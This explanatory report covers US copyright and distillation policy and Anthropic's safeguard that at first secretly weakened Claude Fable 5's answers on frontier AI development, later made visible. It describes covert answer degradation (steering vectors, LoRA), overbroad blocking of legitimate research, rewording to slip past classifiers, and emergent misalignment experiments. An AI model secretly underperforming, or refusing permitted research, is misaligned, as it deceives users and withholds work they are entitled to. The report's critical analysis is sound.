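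Americans have accused their own government of a double standard. On 1 September, the U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) that training AI models on copyrighted text is fair use, meaning US copyright law permits it without the owner's consent. The department filed the statement in the suits that The New York Times, authors and other publishers have brought against OpenAI. It called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative" and warned that if companies had to license everything they trained on, foreign adversaries that did not have to would gain an advantage.

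The filing was apparently the government's first in these cases, and it is advisory and not legally binding, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). It does not cover everything a model does, because the department distinguished training from any outputs that might infringe, as the copyright scholar Matthew Sag explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. The filing also did not reflect a united government, since it surprised key agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn's *DOJ's copyright filing took key agencies by surprise* (2026).

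About a week later, the NSA, CISA and FBI condemned Chinese companies for training on the outputs of American models. In the Lawfare article *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) argues that Washington "can't have it both ways", calling it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing and a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models.

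Critics make the same charge against the companies, which face many lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission or payment. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists an October 2026 post titled "Fair use benefits everyone", but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from training competing models on its outputs.

The two government positions are legally consistent. Fair use is a defence against a claim of copyright infringement, whereas the agencies complained of unauthorized access and broken terms. A company could therefore have a valid fair use defence for copying material and still be liable for how it obtained that material.

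Klaassen's charge is more convincing as a criticism of the government's reasons. The Justice Department wants developers to be free to learn from other people's work because innovation depends on it, and a Chinese developer could make the same argument. The authors have a stronger claim than AI providers in one respect, because they own the copyright in their books, while a provider probably has no copyright in its model's answers. Anyone who defends both positions therefore has to identify some other difference between the two kinds of training.

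### Which replies would also protect authors?

One possible difference is that a provider's customers accept a contract, whereas people who buy a novel or open a free web page usually promise nothing. This argument would also protect a publisher whose readers must log in and accept a ban on AI training. It would not protect a novelist whose book a company bought in a shop, or Anthropic if a company trained on Claude's answers after finding them on a public website.

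The contract reply is also a problem for the Justice Department. If courts enforced every website's ban on AI training, developers would need permission from all of those sites, which is close to the result the department warned against. Anthropic has a similar problem, because it argued in the Reddit case that copyright law overrides Reddit's contract claims.

The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that the Chinese companies allegedly lied to get access. A person can believe that training is fair use and still condemn false accounts, because lying to get access is wrong however the answers are used. The same reasoning would help publishers if a company had disguised its software to get past their blocks. A related principle, that a developer must obtain its material lawfully, would help authors whose books a company took from pirate websites. Judge Alsup applied that principle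 in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), holding that training Claude on books was fair use but that this did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion.

But objecting to deception does not justify punishing everything the government condemns, such as paying for access under one's own name or buying published conversations without knowing how the seller got them. The critics' proposal to limit the Theft Act to cases involving account fraud would bring the bill closer to targeting only deception.

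Defenders of the government can also argue that distillation competes more directly with the original work than ordinary training does. A chatbot trained on Claude's answers does the same job as Claude, while a language model trained on novels mostly does other things. Courts deciding on fair use consider whether a new product replaces the original, so if providers owned their models' outputs, distillation might be harder to defend than ordinary training. But publishers also complain of being replaced. The Times argues that OpenAI's products are substitutes for its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). A reader who gets the news from ChatGPT has less reason to visit a newspaper's website. A novelist's case is harder to make, because no chatbot answer replaces a particular novel, though machine-written novels may compete for the same readers.

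The Justice Department rejected a broad version of the competition argument. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a judge suggested that AI training could harm authors by filling the market with competing works, even if none copied a protected text. The department called the court's treatment of market harm "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). A distilled model also competes mainly by writing new text, so by the department's reasoning, the customers a provider loses to it should not count as copyright harm either.

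The table applies the three replies to particular cases.

| Whose work, and how the developer got it | Contract accepted? | Deception or unlawful access? | Direct competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, through false accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer trains a rival chatbot |
| Anthropic's, from a public website | No | No | Yes, if the developer trains a rival chatbot |
| A novelist's, from a purchased book | No | No | Disputed |
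| A novelist's, from a pirate library | No | Yes | Disputed |
| A newspaper's, from free web pages | Only if the site's terms bind visitors | Only if the developer evaded a block | Arguably, if the chatbot answers questions about the news |

The government could defend its two positions on grounds of national interest rather than fairness. It wants American developers to have as much training data as possible and Chinese developers to have as little of America's as possible, and both positions serve that aim. This is consistent as industrial policy, but it does nothing for American authors, whose work the companies use without paying. It also doesn't justify the competition clauses, because they bind American start-ups as well as Chinese laboratories.

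National security is a better justification, because a government can reasonably try to keep dangerous capabilities from a rival's armed forces whatever its view of copyright. But it is a stronger reason to protect particular capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, than to campaign against distillation in general. The agencies' complaint against Alibaba, for instance, includes the copying of customer-service skills.

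## When do providers limit a model's help with AI research?

US officials have so far focused on the copying of models. Anthropic addressed the other concern, engineering help, when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against helping users develop frontier language models. At first, the safeguard weakened Fable's answers without notice to the user. Critics objected within hours, and within two days Anthropic had apologized and replaced it with a visible one. Several Claude models still have the visible version.

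### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in section 1.5 of Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document describing the model's tests and protections. The company has since rewritten that section, but the programmer Simon Willison copied much of the original into his blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Interconnects quotes a passage that Willison left out.

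In the original, Anthropic announced "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", where LLM stands for large language model. Fable's other new safeguards, for cybersecurity, biology and distillation, could pass a request to a weaker model, and users were told when this happened. Anthropic wrote that the interventions for LLM development "will not be visible to the user". Fable would answer these requests itself, with its effectiveness limited "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

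Anthropic gave three examples of the work it had in mind. One was building pretraining pipelines, the software that gathers and cleans the text for the first and largest stage of a model's training. Another was distributed training infrastructure, which divides a training run among thousands of chips and keeps it going when some fail. The third was designing machine-learning accelerators, chips made for AI calculations.

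These tasks matter most to a developer that trains a large model from scratch. Claude did none of them when it fine-tuned Gemma on a single processor in the PostTrainBench experiment, so the safeguard would probably not have applied. It is less clear whether it would have applied to Karpathy's experiment, because the agent was rewriting code that trains a language model, but the model was tiny.

### Three ways to weaken an answer

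Suppose an engineer pastes in some code and asks why a training run slows down when it moves from 64 chips to 512. If the provider hasn't limited the model's help, the model might find the faulty line.

With prompt modification, the provider's software adds an instruction to the user's request before the model reads it, such as to answer only in general terms. If the user asks why a training run is slow, the model then lists common causes without mentioning the instruction. This is easy to set up, but a persistent user might get the model to repeat the added text.

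A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations instead. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The provider can run the model on many detailed engineering answers and many vague ones, average the activations at one layer for each group, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{vague}} - \bar{h}_{\text{detailed}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

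Here *h* is the model's activations while it answers the engineer, and *h*′ is the altered activations it passes to the next layer. Adding *v* pushes the answer towards vagueness, and *α* sets how strongly. If *α* is too large, the text becomes incoherent, which the engineer would notice.

The best-known form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning is LoRA, the method that Nief and colleagues examined in their work on hidden traits. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix *W* of the model's weights:

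$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix *W* contains about 16.8 million parameters. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 parameters, about 0.4 percent as many. A provider could train *B* and *A* on mediocre answers to questions about AI engineering and load them only when a request seems to be about that subject.

Anthropic wrote only about limiting effectiveness. It did not specify in the passage which method it used for which requests, or how much worse the answers became. The second omission is more important because a vague answer wastes an engineer's time, while a subtly wrong one could ruin an expensive training run. Users had no way to check which kind they were getting.

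### Anthropic's two reasons

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) keeps both of the company's reasons for the limits. One is that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing them technically "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". If Anthropic relied on the terms alone, only the rivals that broke them would get Claude's help.

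The argument is sound but incomplete, because Anthropic's terms depend on what the customer is building, whereas the safeguard depends on the task. A university group designing an experimental AI chip does not compete with Claude, yet its requests fall within one of Anthropic's three examples. A start-up that uses Claude to help fine-tune an open-weight model into a rival chatbot breaks the terms, but may never ask for anything covered by those examples.

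The other reason is the pace of AI development. Anthropic relied on section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report, one of its regular assessments of the dangers its models pose. In that section, it had raised a concern about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" with risks like those of Anthropic's own systems, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It added in the system card that it was still uncertain how severe these risks were.

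If Fable helped a careless developer match Fable's abilities six months sooner, and the developer released its model with no filter on requests about biological weapons, Anthropic's filter would not protect anyone from that model. But the safeguard applies regardless of how careful a developer is, so a company with better protections than Anthropic's would get the same weakened answers as one with none. To weaken answers only for careless developers, Anthropic would have to know who its customers are and assess their safety practices.

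Anthropic's own assessment also complicates the argument. Elsewhere in the card, it concluded that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Anthropic therefore restricted outsiders' use at a much lower level of ability than the one at which it would classify the model as a serious automation risk. This is consistent with the second reason, since a tool can speed up a rival's engineers without replacing them.

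The concern about pace has since gained support. By November, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If competitors could get a similar speedup from the same models, Anthropic would have more reason to worry about careless competitors, and more commercial reason to withhold the help from all of them.

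Anthropic has not always presented the measure as being about the speed of AI progress. In the revised card's discussion of possible model welfare, it calls the measure's original version "competitive use safeguards". Its developer documentation says the flagged requests could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict, and doesn't mention the speed of AI progress. Both reasons may be sincere, but customers see the commercial one when Claude turns down a request.

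### The reaction

Goldman (2026) reports several objections to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for research in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that companies exaggerate AI risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while limiting everyone else.

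Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Claude would now become "a bit dumb" when someone worked on AI for Alzheimer's disease. By Anthropic's description, a medical model of ordinary size should not have triggered the safeguard. But the secrecy caused trouble far beyond the 0.03 percent, because a medical researcher who got a poor answer could not rule out the safeguard as the cause.

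Much of the anger was about the secrecy rather than the restriction. In Interconnects, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to restrict cybersecurity and biology, and found the visible filters for those subjects consistent, if frustrating. Lambert asked why Anthropic had not built a classifier to downgrade AI research requests too. Willison also rejected the restriction's aim. He found the talk of recursive self-improvement "pretty science-fiction" and disliked a safeguard that slowed research that conflicted with Anthropic's own goals.

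Some users focused more on the model than on its restrictions. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that Fable clearly outperformed almost every other public model. Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, also praised it but conceded its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### The reversal

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would openly go to Opus 4.8 starting that week. Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

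Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and noted the change at the front. It removed the hidden methods and the 0.03 percent estimate from section 1.5, along with the remark that recent models could accelerate their own development. It kept the three examples of restricted work and wrote that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". It acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and said it would work on precision later.

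Anthropic's apps now send a restricted request to an Opus model by default and show a notice naming the model that answered. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason. The customer's software can then send the request to another model, or the customer can let Anthropic do so automatically.

The reversal did not satisfy everyone. Lambert credited Anthropic with quickly addressing a key concern but thought the change did not fully restore trust. In a second post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wrote that dropping this kind of refusal altogether would be much better. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the original policy a serious mistake that Anthropic had fixed within 48 hours.

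Users had little time to try the new version. They lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's archive page for the card, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored the model.

### Hidden limits against visible ones

Anthropic explained why it originally chose a hidden safeguard in a statement that Willison reproduces. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A provider can target a hidden one more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

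Suppose each wording of a forbidden request has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past a classifier. If the user is notified of every block, they will need 20 attempts on average and have a 92 percent chance of succeeding within 50. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that catches one wording will usually catch similar ones. But a program can try thousands of wordings, and Anthropic has alleged that one laboratory did so against its distillation classifier. To stop such attempts, the provider has to flag borderline requests as well as clearly forbidden ones, and many borderline requests are harmless.

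If the provider hides the limit, a user trying to evade it gets an answer every time and has to work out whether it is weak. For the engineer with the slow training run, that could mean testing the suggested fix on 512 chips. The provider can therefore flag only the clearest cases and let some targets through, because those users will not know that they got past the limit.

Developers can still probe hidden limits, though more slowly. A well-funded laboratory could ask questions to which it already knows the answers, or compare Fable's work with that of an older model. Its engineers are also better able than a student to notice a poor answer, so secrecy protects least against the most capable developers and is most misleading to the least experienced users.

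Honest users cannot report a mistake that they do not know about, so a hidden limit deprives the provider of complaints it would need to make the safeguard more accurate. Anthropic now asks users to report wrongly blocked requests for this purpose. Hiding the limit also meant that no one outside the company could have checked the 0.03 percent figure.

Customers also cannot trust their results, because a failed experiment may be due to a bad idea, an ordinary error by the model, or a deliberately weakened answer. One risk Anthropic lists for its models is that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. A customer trying to detect such sabotage would have found it much harder if Anthropic had also been weakening answers on purpose.

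Anthropic disclosed the policy, which is better than adopting it in secret. Users of any model also see little of what shapes its answers, because developers train models to avoid certain subjects without giving notice each time. But people who ask a direct engineering question normally assume that the model is trying to answer it. Once a provider announces exceptions that nobody can observe, anyone working near the restricted subjects can no longer safely assume this.

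Anthropic's charge for blocked requests applies to AI development as well as distillation, and it reduces one weakness of visible limits. Under an earlier version of its API documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic did not charge for requests it blocked before Claude had written anything, or count them towards the customer's usage limits.

Charging for blocked requests is a weak deterrent on its own. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 12,000 blocked requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $240. Usage limits and account bans are likely to matter more to a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

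### Why a good classifier can be mostly wrong

False alarms are hard to avoid because frontier AI development makes up so little of what people do with Claude. Suppose customers send 10 million requests, and the provider wants to stop 3,000 of them. That share matches Anthropic's figure of 0.03 percent, although Anthropic was estimating the share of requests its safeguard would affect, not the share it should affect. The error rates below are also illustrative, not measurements of Anthropic's classifier.

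Suppose 3,000 of 10 million requests are targets. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the targets flags 2,850 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other 9,997,000 requests, that adds 49,985 false alarms. Only about 5 percent of the roughly 52,800 flagged requests are targets.

In general, if a share *π* of requests are targets, the classifier catches a share *c* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of flagged requests that are really targets is:

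$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

When *π* is tiny, the result depends mainly on *f*, so catching every target rather than 95 percent of them would hardly change it. The table shows the effect of reducing false alarms instead. Its last row is for a narrow classifier of the kind that a hidden limit makes practical.

| Targets caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Targets flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged requests that are targets |
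|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 2,850 | 49,985 | 5% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 2,850 | 9,997 | 22% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 2,850 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 60% | 0.005% | 1,800 | 500 | 78% |

The narrow classifier flags 2,300 requests, or 0.023 percent of traffic. Most of these are targets, but it misses 1,200 others. If the limit were visible, the people who sent the missed requests would learn which wordings work and could share them.

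According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the AI-development safeguard had one of the lowest false-alarm rates among the company's safeguards as of September, but the company does not give the rate there. If 3,000 of every 10 million requests were the kind the safeguard is meant to catch, even a low false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would mean that more than three-quarters of flagged requests were harmless. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on the actual false-alarm rate and the number of requests the safeguard is meant to catch.

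False alarms would also fall unevenly, because requests unrelated to AI, such as asking for a recipe, are unlikely to trigger this safeguard. If AI engineering accounts for 2 percent of all requests and all the false alarms occur there, the classifier in the first row would flag about a quarter of the harmless engineering requests. Academic and commercial AI researchers, including those working on safety, would bear nearly all of the burden.

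False alarms are more likely in long tasks. An agent that sends 100 requests, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 39 percent chance of at least one. According to Anthropic, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a research paper the agent opens could trigger one. In the apps, a conversation that has been switched to the weaker model stays there until the user changes it back.

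Each mistake usually does little harm, because Opus is capable and will answer most of these requests. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback, though that figure covered the visible safeguards for other subjects. The harm can be greater in software built on the API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that a blocked request comes back as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. If the program belongs to another company, its users learn of the block only if that company tells them.

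Anthropic also tells users that editing a blocked message before retrying often helps. This is sensible advice for someone whose request was harmless, but a person probing the classifier would also edit and retry.

Verifying users could help providers stop evaders while still serving honest users. Anthropic already lets life-science organizations and security professionals apply for fewer restrictions in their fields. Its help pages list no such programme for AI researchers, although it is starting to consider signs that an account is trustworthy. A university laboratory could plausibly qualify for such a programme, but a competing AI company probably would not, however good its safeguards, as long as providers also restrict this use for commercial reasons.

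### Which Claude models still have the safeguard

Anthropic has kept the safeguard and extended it to a cheaper line of models.

| Model | Safeguard against AI-development help | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, as first released | Yes, hidden | Fable answers less effectively |
| Fable 5, after the reversal | Yes, visible | Falls back to an Opus model or is blocked |
| Opus 5 | No | Not applicable |
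| Fable 5.1 | Yes, visible | Falls back to an Opus model or is blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes, visible | Falls back to Opus 5 or is blocked |
| Fable 5.2 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's examples of work it limits help with now include distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and kernel development for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that makes a chip carry out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, as fast as possible. Developers who use less common chips need to write more kernels themselves. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but the list is not complete, so Anthropic may still limit help with them.

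Anthropic sets the limit according to how capable the model is, as its Opus models show. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that Opus 5 does not switch to another model for questions about frontier AI development, while Opus 5.5 does for a small set of tasks, such as writing kernels for certain accelerators. If Opus 5.5 declines a request, the developer can therefore use Opus 5 instead. Fable 5 originally sent such requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the available help has improved as Anthropic has released better models. In practice, the safeguard delays developers' access to the best help by about one model generation.

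It is less clear whether Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has the AI-development safeguard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Mowshowitz writes that the two models differ mainly in those fields. These descriptions do not show that Anthropic has dropped the AI-development safeguard, because the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which has the safeguard, also mentions only biology and cybersecurity. But the help page and API documentation that confirm the safeguard for Fable 5.1 do not name Fable 5.2. Anthropic's documentation also lists Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having safety classifiers, without specifying whether they cover AI development.

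### Other providers

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or xAI similarly limit their models' help with AI development. All three forbid customers from developing competing models, so they could give the same contractual reason as Anthropic. But a contract clause does not show that any classifier enforces it. In June, Lambert thought no earlier safety measures had changed access to modern language models as much as Fable's had, but another provider could have introduced something comparable since.

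An outsider could test for a visible safeguard by sending each company's models the same questions about pretraining, distributed training and chip design, and recording any refusals or switches to another model. A hidden safeguard would be much harder to find. The tester would need to compare the model's performance on pairs of equally difficult tasks, one from frontier AI development and one from another kind of large-scale computing.

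If a model solved 60 percent of 200 ordinary tasks and 50 percent of 200 matched AI research tasks, the gap would be only weak evidence that the provider had limited its help, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The model might also do worse on the AI tasks because it has seen fewer good examples of frontier AI engineering, since companies keep much of that work private. A provider could therefore make its model slightly less helpful with AI research for a long time before outsiders could prove it.

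## What do the restrictions do to safety research and open science?

Safety researchers outside the large AI companies fine-tune language models, write training code and collect a stronger model's answers, much as a company building a rival model does. The competition clauses make no exception for research, and the content of a request doesn't always reveal its purpose to a classifier. Even so, the clauses and classifiers don't often block a safety project outright. They hinder researchers more when the subject of study is a commercial model itself, because no other model can take its place.

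### Which research the restrictions affect

| Research | Does a competition clause stand in the way? | Does Anthropic's AI-development safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model with a deliberate flaw | Rarely, under business terms | Unlikely |
| Interpretability work on open-weight models | No | Only through a false alarm |
| New methods of safety training | Yes, if the result is a competing chatbot | Possibly, for large training runs |
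| Repeating a published experiment on a commercial model | No | Only if the experiment resembles frontier development |
| Using a commercial model as a grader | Not if the scores only measure | Only through a false alarm |
| Measuring a model's skill at frontier AI development | No | Yes |

Researchers deliberately train flaws into models to learn how the flaws arise and how to detect them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes. The model then answered about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions with hostile statements, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect was weaker in open-weight Qwen models. The programming answers came from a dataset that Anthropic's researchers had made with Claude, and GPT-4o graded the results, so the experiment depended on two companies' commercial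 models.

A Qwen model that writes insecure code does not compete with anyone's products, so the business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic should allow this kind of work. It is less clear whether a researcher with a personal Claude subscription may do it, because Anthropic's consumer clause may cover all models. Anthropic's help article adds to the doubt by listing open-ended text generation as a prohibited use. Researchers can avoid the question by modifying the provider's own model. OpenAI's business agreement permits this, and under Anthropic's service-specific terms, using its fine-tuning service does not breach the training ban as long as the training serves only the customer's use of that service. But researchers never receive the modified model's weights, so they can study its outputs but not its internals.

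Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations represent. They need the model's weights to do this, so they would have to use open-weight models even if commercial models' terms had no competition clauses. They still use commercial models to write code and describe what they find. In 2023, for example, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Such descriptions aren't used to train a model, but requests for help with this work can look like requests to improve a language model. Mowshowitz quotes an interpretability researcher's tip that Fable would help as long as the request kept repeating "for safety reasons" and never contained the word "improve", though he presumes the researcher was mostly joking.

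Research on safety training is the most exposed to the restrictions, because it produces trained models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a training dataset, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether people could later teach them the missing material. A team doing this today would need a pretraining pipeline and a way to divide the work among many chips, both of which were among Anthropic's original examples of restricted work. Anthropic's help page limits the safeguard to a "narrow set" of frontier tasks, and a model of this size is far from the frontier. However, a question about why a training run stalls may look the same for a small model as for a frontier one.

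The competition clause can also apply to safety training, regardless of the developer's intentions. If a university has Claude write 50,000 careful refusals, trains an open-weight model on them and releases a safer general chatbot, it has built something people can use instead of Claude.

Using a commercial model as a grader raises fewer problems, because a researcher who asks GPT to score two models' answers and publishes the result has not developed a model. The problem arises if the researcher uses the scores to train a competing model.

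The contracts allow researchers to measure how well a commercial model does frontier AI research, but the safeguard diverts the tasks they want to measure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics of the original hidden version feared academics would be unable to benchmark the model. The visible version reduces this problem but does not remove it. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluator METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A university group with an ordinary Fable account would struggle to check that judgment, because Opus would handle some of the most relevant tasks instead.

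### Documented harm and feared harm

The best-documented effect of the hidden safeguard is that it made safety researchers hesitant to use Fable. The day after the release, a safety researcher who had asked many friends in the field reported that almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and that they were very reluctant to use the model. They worked on interpretability and on pretraining and fine-tuning for safety, all close to the boundary of "frontier LLM development". This was an informal poll of one person's friends at the height of the controversy, but their uncertainty was reasonable because Anthropic had given three examples and no definition. Lambert also wrote that it was impossible to trust the best model in the world for professional work on building models.

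Since Anthropic made the safeguard visible, users have been able to report false alarms. One user, who was checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint, asked Fable for help fixing it, and Fable passed the request to Opus 4.8. The user found the answer good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice. Mowshowitz could not get Fable to discuss its own system card, but found that Opus 4.8 did so well. It is unclear which of Fable's classifiers his request triggered. Anthropic acknowledges in its API documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the AI-development category, but does not estimate how often this happens to researchers.

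There seems to be no public account of researchers abandoning a safety project because of a competition clause or the AI-development safeguard. This is weak evidence that no such projects exist, because people seldom publish papers about projects they gave up, and a cautious university lawyer can stop a project before anyone outside hears of it. But it suggests that claims of widespread damage to safety research go beyond what critics have documented.

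Restrictions other than bans on competing have demonstrably interrupted research. In December 2023, Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist who was testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from films. Southen opened two more accounts, and Midjourney banned those too. Earlier that year, OpenAI gave users three days' notice before shutting down Codex, an early programming model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton pointed out that about a hundred papers had used it. After protests, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers. Both cases show how much a study can depend on one company's decision.

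### Open datasets from Alpaca to Olmo

The clauses have had a clearer effect on open datasets. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions and answers. They trained Meta's LLaMA on these to make Alpaca. They released the data for non-commercial use only, citing OpenAI's ban on competing models as one reason.

Later that month a group from several universities trained Vicuna, another version of LLaMA, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The group used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna's answers against ChatGPT's. The group released the weights but not the conversations, so other researchers could use the model but couldn't check its training data.

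The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, is an example of how open developers have adapted. It publishes its models' training data as well as their weights, so it cannot hide which other models it used to generate that data. In 2024 it released the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3 under a licence that allows commercial use, with a warning that some of the text came from third-party models and was subject to separate terms. This leaves the problem to the data's users, because Ai2 can license only its own rights in the collection. It cannot, for example, exempt a startup with an OpenAI account from OpenAI's terms.

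Ai2 then moved towards teacher models with permissive licences. Its report on OLMo 2 describes adapting the Tülu 3 recipe with a focus on "permissive data". For Olmo 3, in 2025, it built part of the data by pairing better answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with worse ones from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of the size. Training on such pairs teaches a model to prefer the better kind of answer.

Developers had reasons besides legal caution to switch to open-weight teachers. These models' full reasoning is visible, and in several experiments, students trained on their outputs did at least as well as those trained on commercial models' outputs. Muennighoff and colleagues built the first version of s1 on Gemini's reasoning traces, then released a second version using DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same 1,000 questions. OpenThoughts-Agent and Inkling also relied on Chinese open-weight teachers. The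 clauses have therefore probably reinforced a shift that open developers had other reasons to make, and helped make American open science dependent on Chinese companies' models.

Commercial outputs still get into open datasets through web pages. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an invisible watermark that the company adds, under an EU code of practice, to text from models it released after 2 August 2026. Anthropic offers a watermark detection service to certain organizations, including independent researchers. Dataset maintainers could in principle use it to find and remove Claude's text, but the service is only in private preview and cannot identify text from older Claude models.

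### The Apache review

Open-source software projects must also decide whether they can accept AI-generated code. The Apache Software Foundation (ASF), a non-profit that hosts many widely used projects, reviewed the terms of dozens of AI tools in August 2026. Its findings are a draft, not yet official guidance. The reviewers checked whether each tool's terms restrict the generated code in ways that conflict with the Open Source Definition, the accepted list of conditions for open-source licences. One condition is that anyone may use the software for any purpose, including to compete with its author.

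Ordinary code from Claude, ChatGPT, the Gemini API and Grok passed. All four companies have competition clauses, but those clauses bind only the customer. The ASF makes this point about Lovable, an app-building service whose ban on training competing models applies to the person who generated the code, not to people who later receive it. A programmer can therefore contribute code written by Claude to an Apache project, and someone else can use that project to build a chatbot.

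The ASF put Windsurf, a coding tool, in its prohibited category because the tool's terms apply a ban on competing products to the output itself. The category also includes several open-weight models, such as Llama 2, whose licence restricts the use of outputs to improve other models, and the original DeepSeek-V3, whose licence limits what people may do with its output. R1 passed because it has the MIT licence. For this purpose, some downloadable models are more restrictive than the commercial services.

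The review cannot settle whether someone may train a model on a tool's output. A contributor with a Claude account is still bound by Anthropic's terms after the code passes review. The ASF also had to check each model version separately. Five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder passed, but the three-billion-parameter one did not, because its licence allows only non-commercial research and evaluation. If a dataset names its teacher model only as "Qwen", users cannot tell what their rights are.

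### When an experiment fails for an unknown reason

To reproduce an experiment, a second team needs to know which model the first team used and be able to use it under the same conditions. An undisclosed limit on the model's help prevents both.

Suppose a hidden safeguard classifies programs written for a cluster of chips as frontier development and weakens Fable's answers about them. One team plants errors in 50 programs that each train a small model on a single chip, and reports that Fable found 30 of them. A second team plants the same errors in versions written for a cluster, and Fable finds 18. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in sixty. Unaware of the safeguard, the second team might wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke or that Fable cannot handle larger programs. If the team studies deception, it might wrongly suspect that Fable noticed the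 errors and chose to hide them. Repeating the test might not expose the mistake, because the safeguard could weaken Fable's answers each time.

With the visible version, the second team can tell which model produced each response if it records the model name, which is included in every API response according to Anthropic's documentation. But after one fallback, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those responses lack the usual marker of a switch, so a team that checks only for the marker will mistake some of Opus's answers for Fable's. If the team lets Anthropic choose the fallback model, that choice may also change between the original study and the replication. Researchers can avoid this by naming the fallback model themselves or by treating every blocked request as missing.

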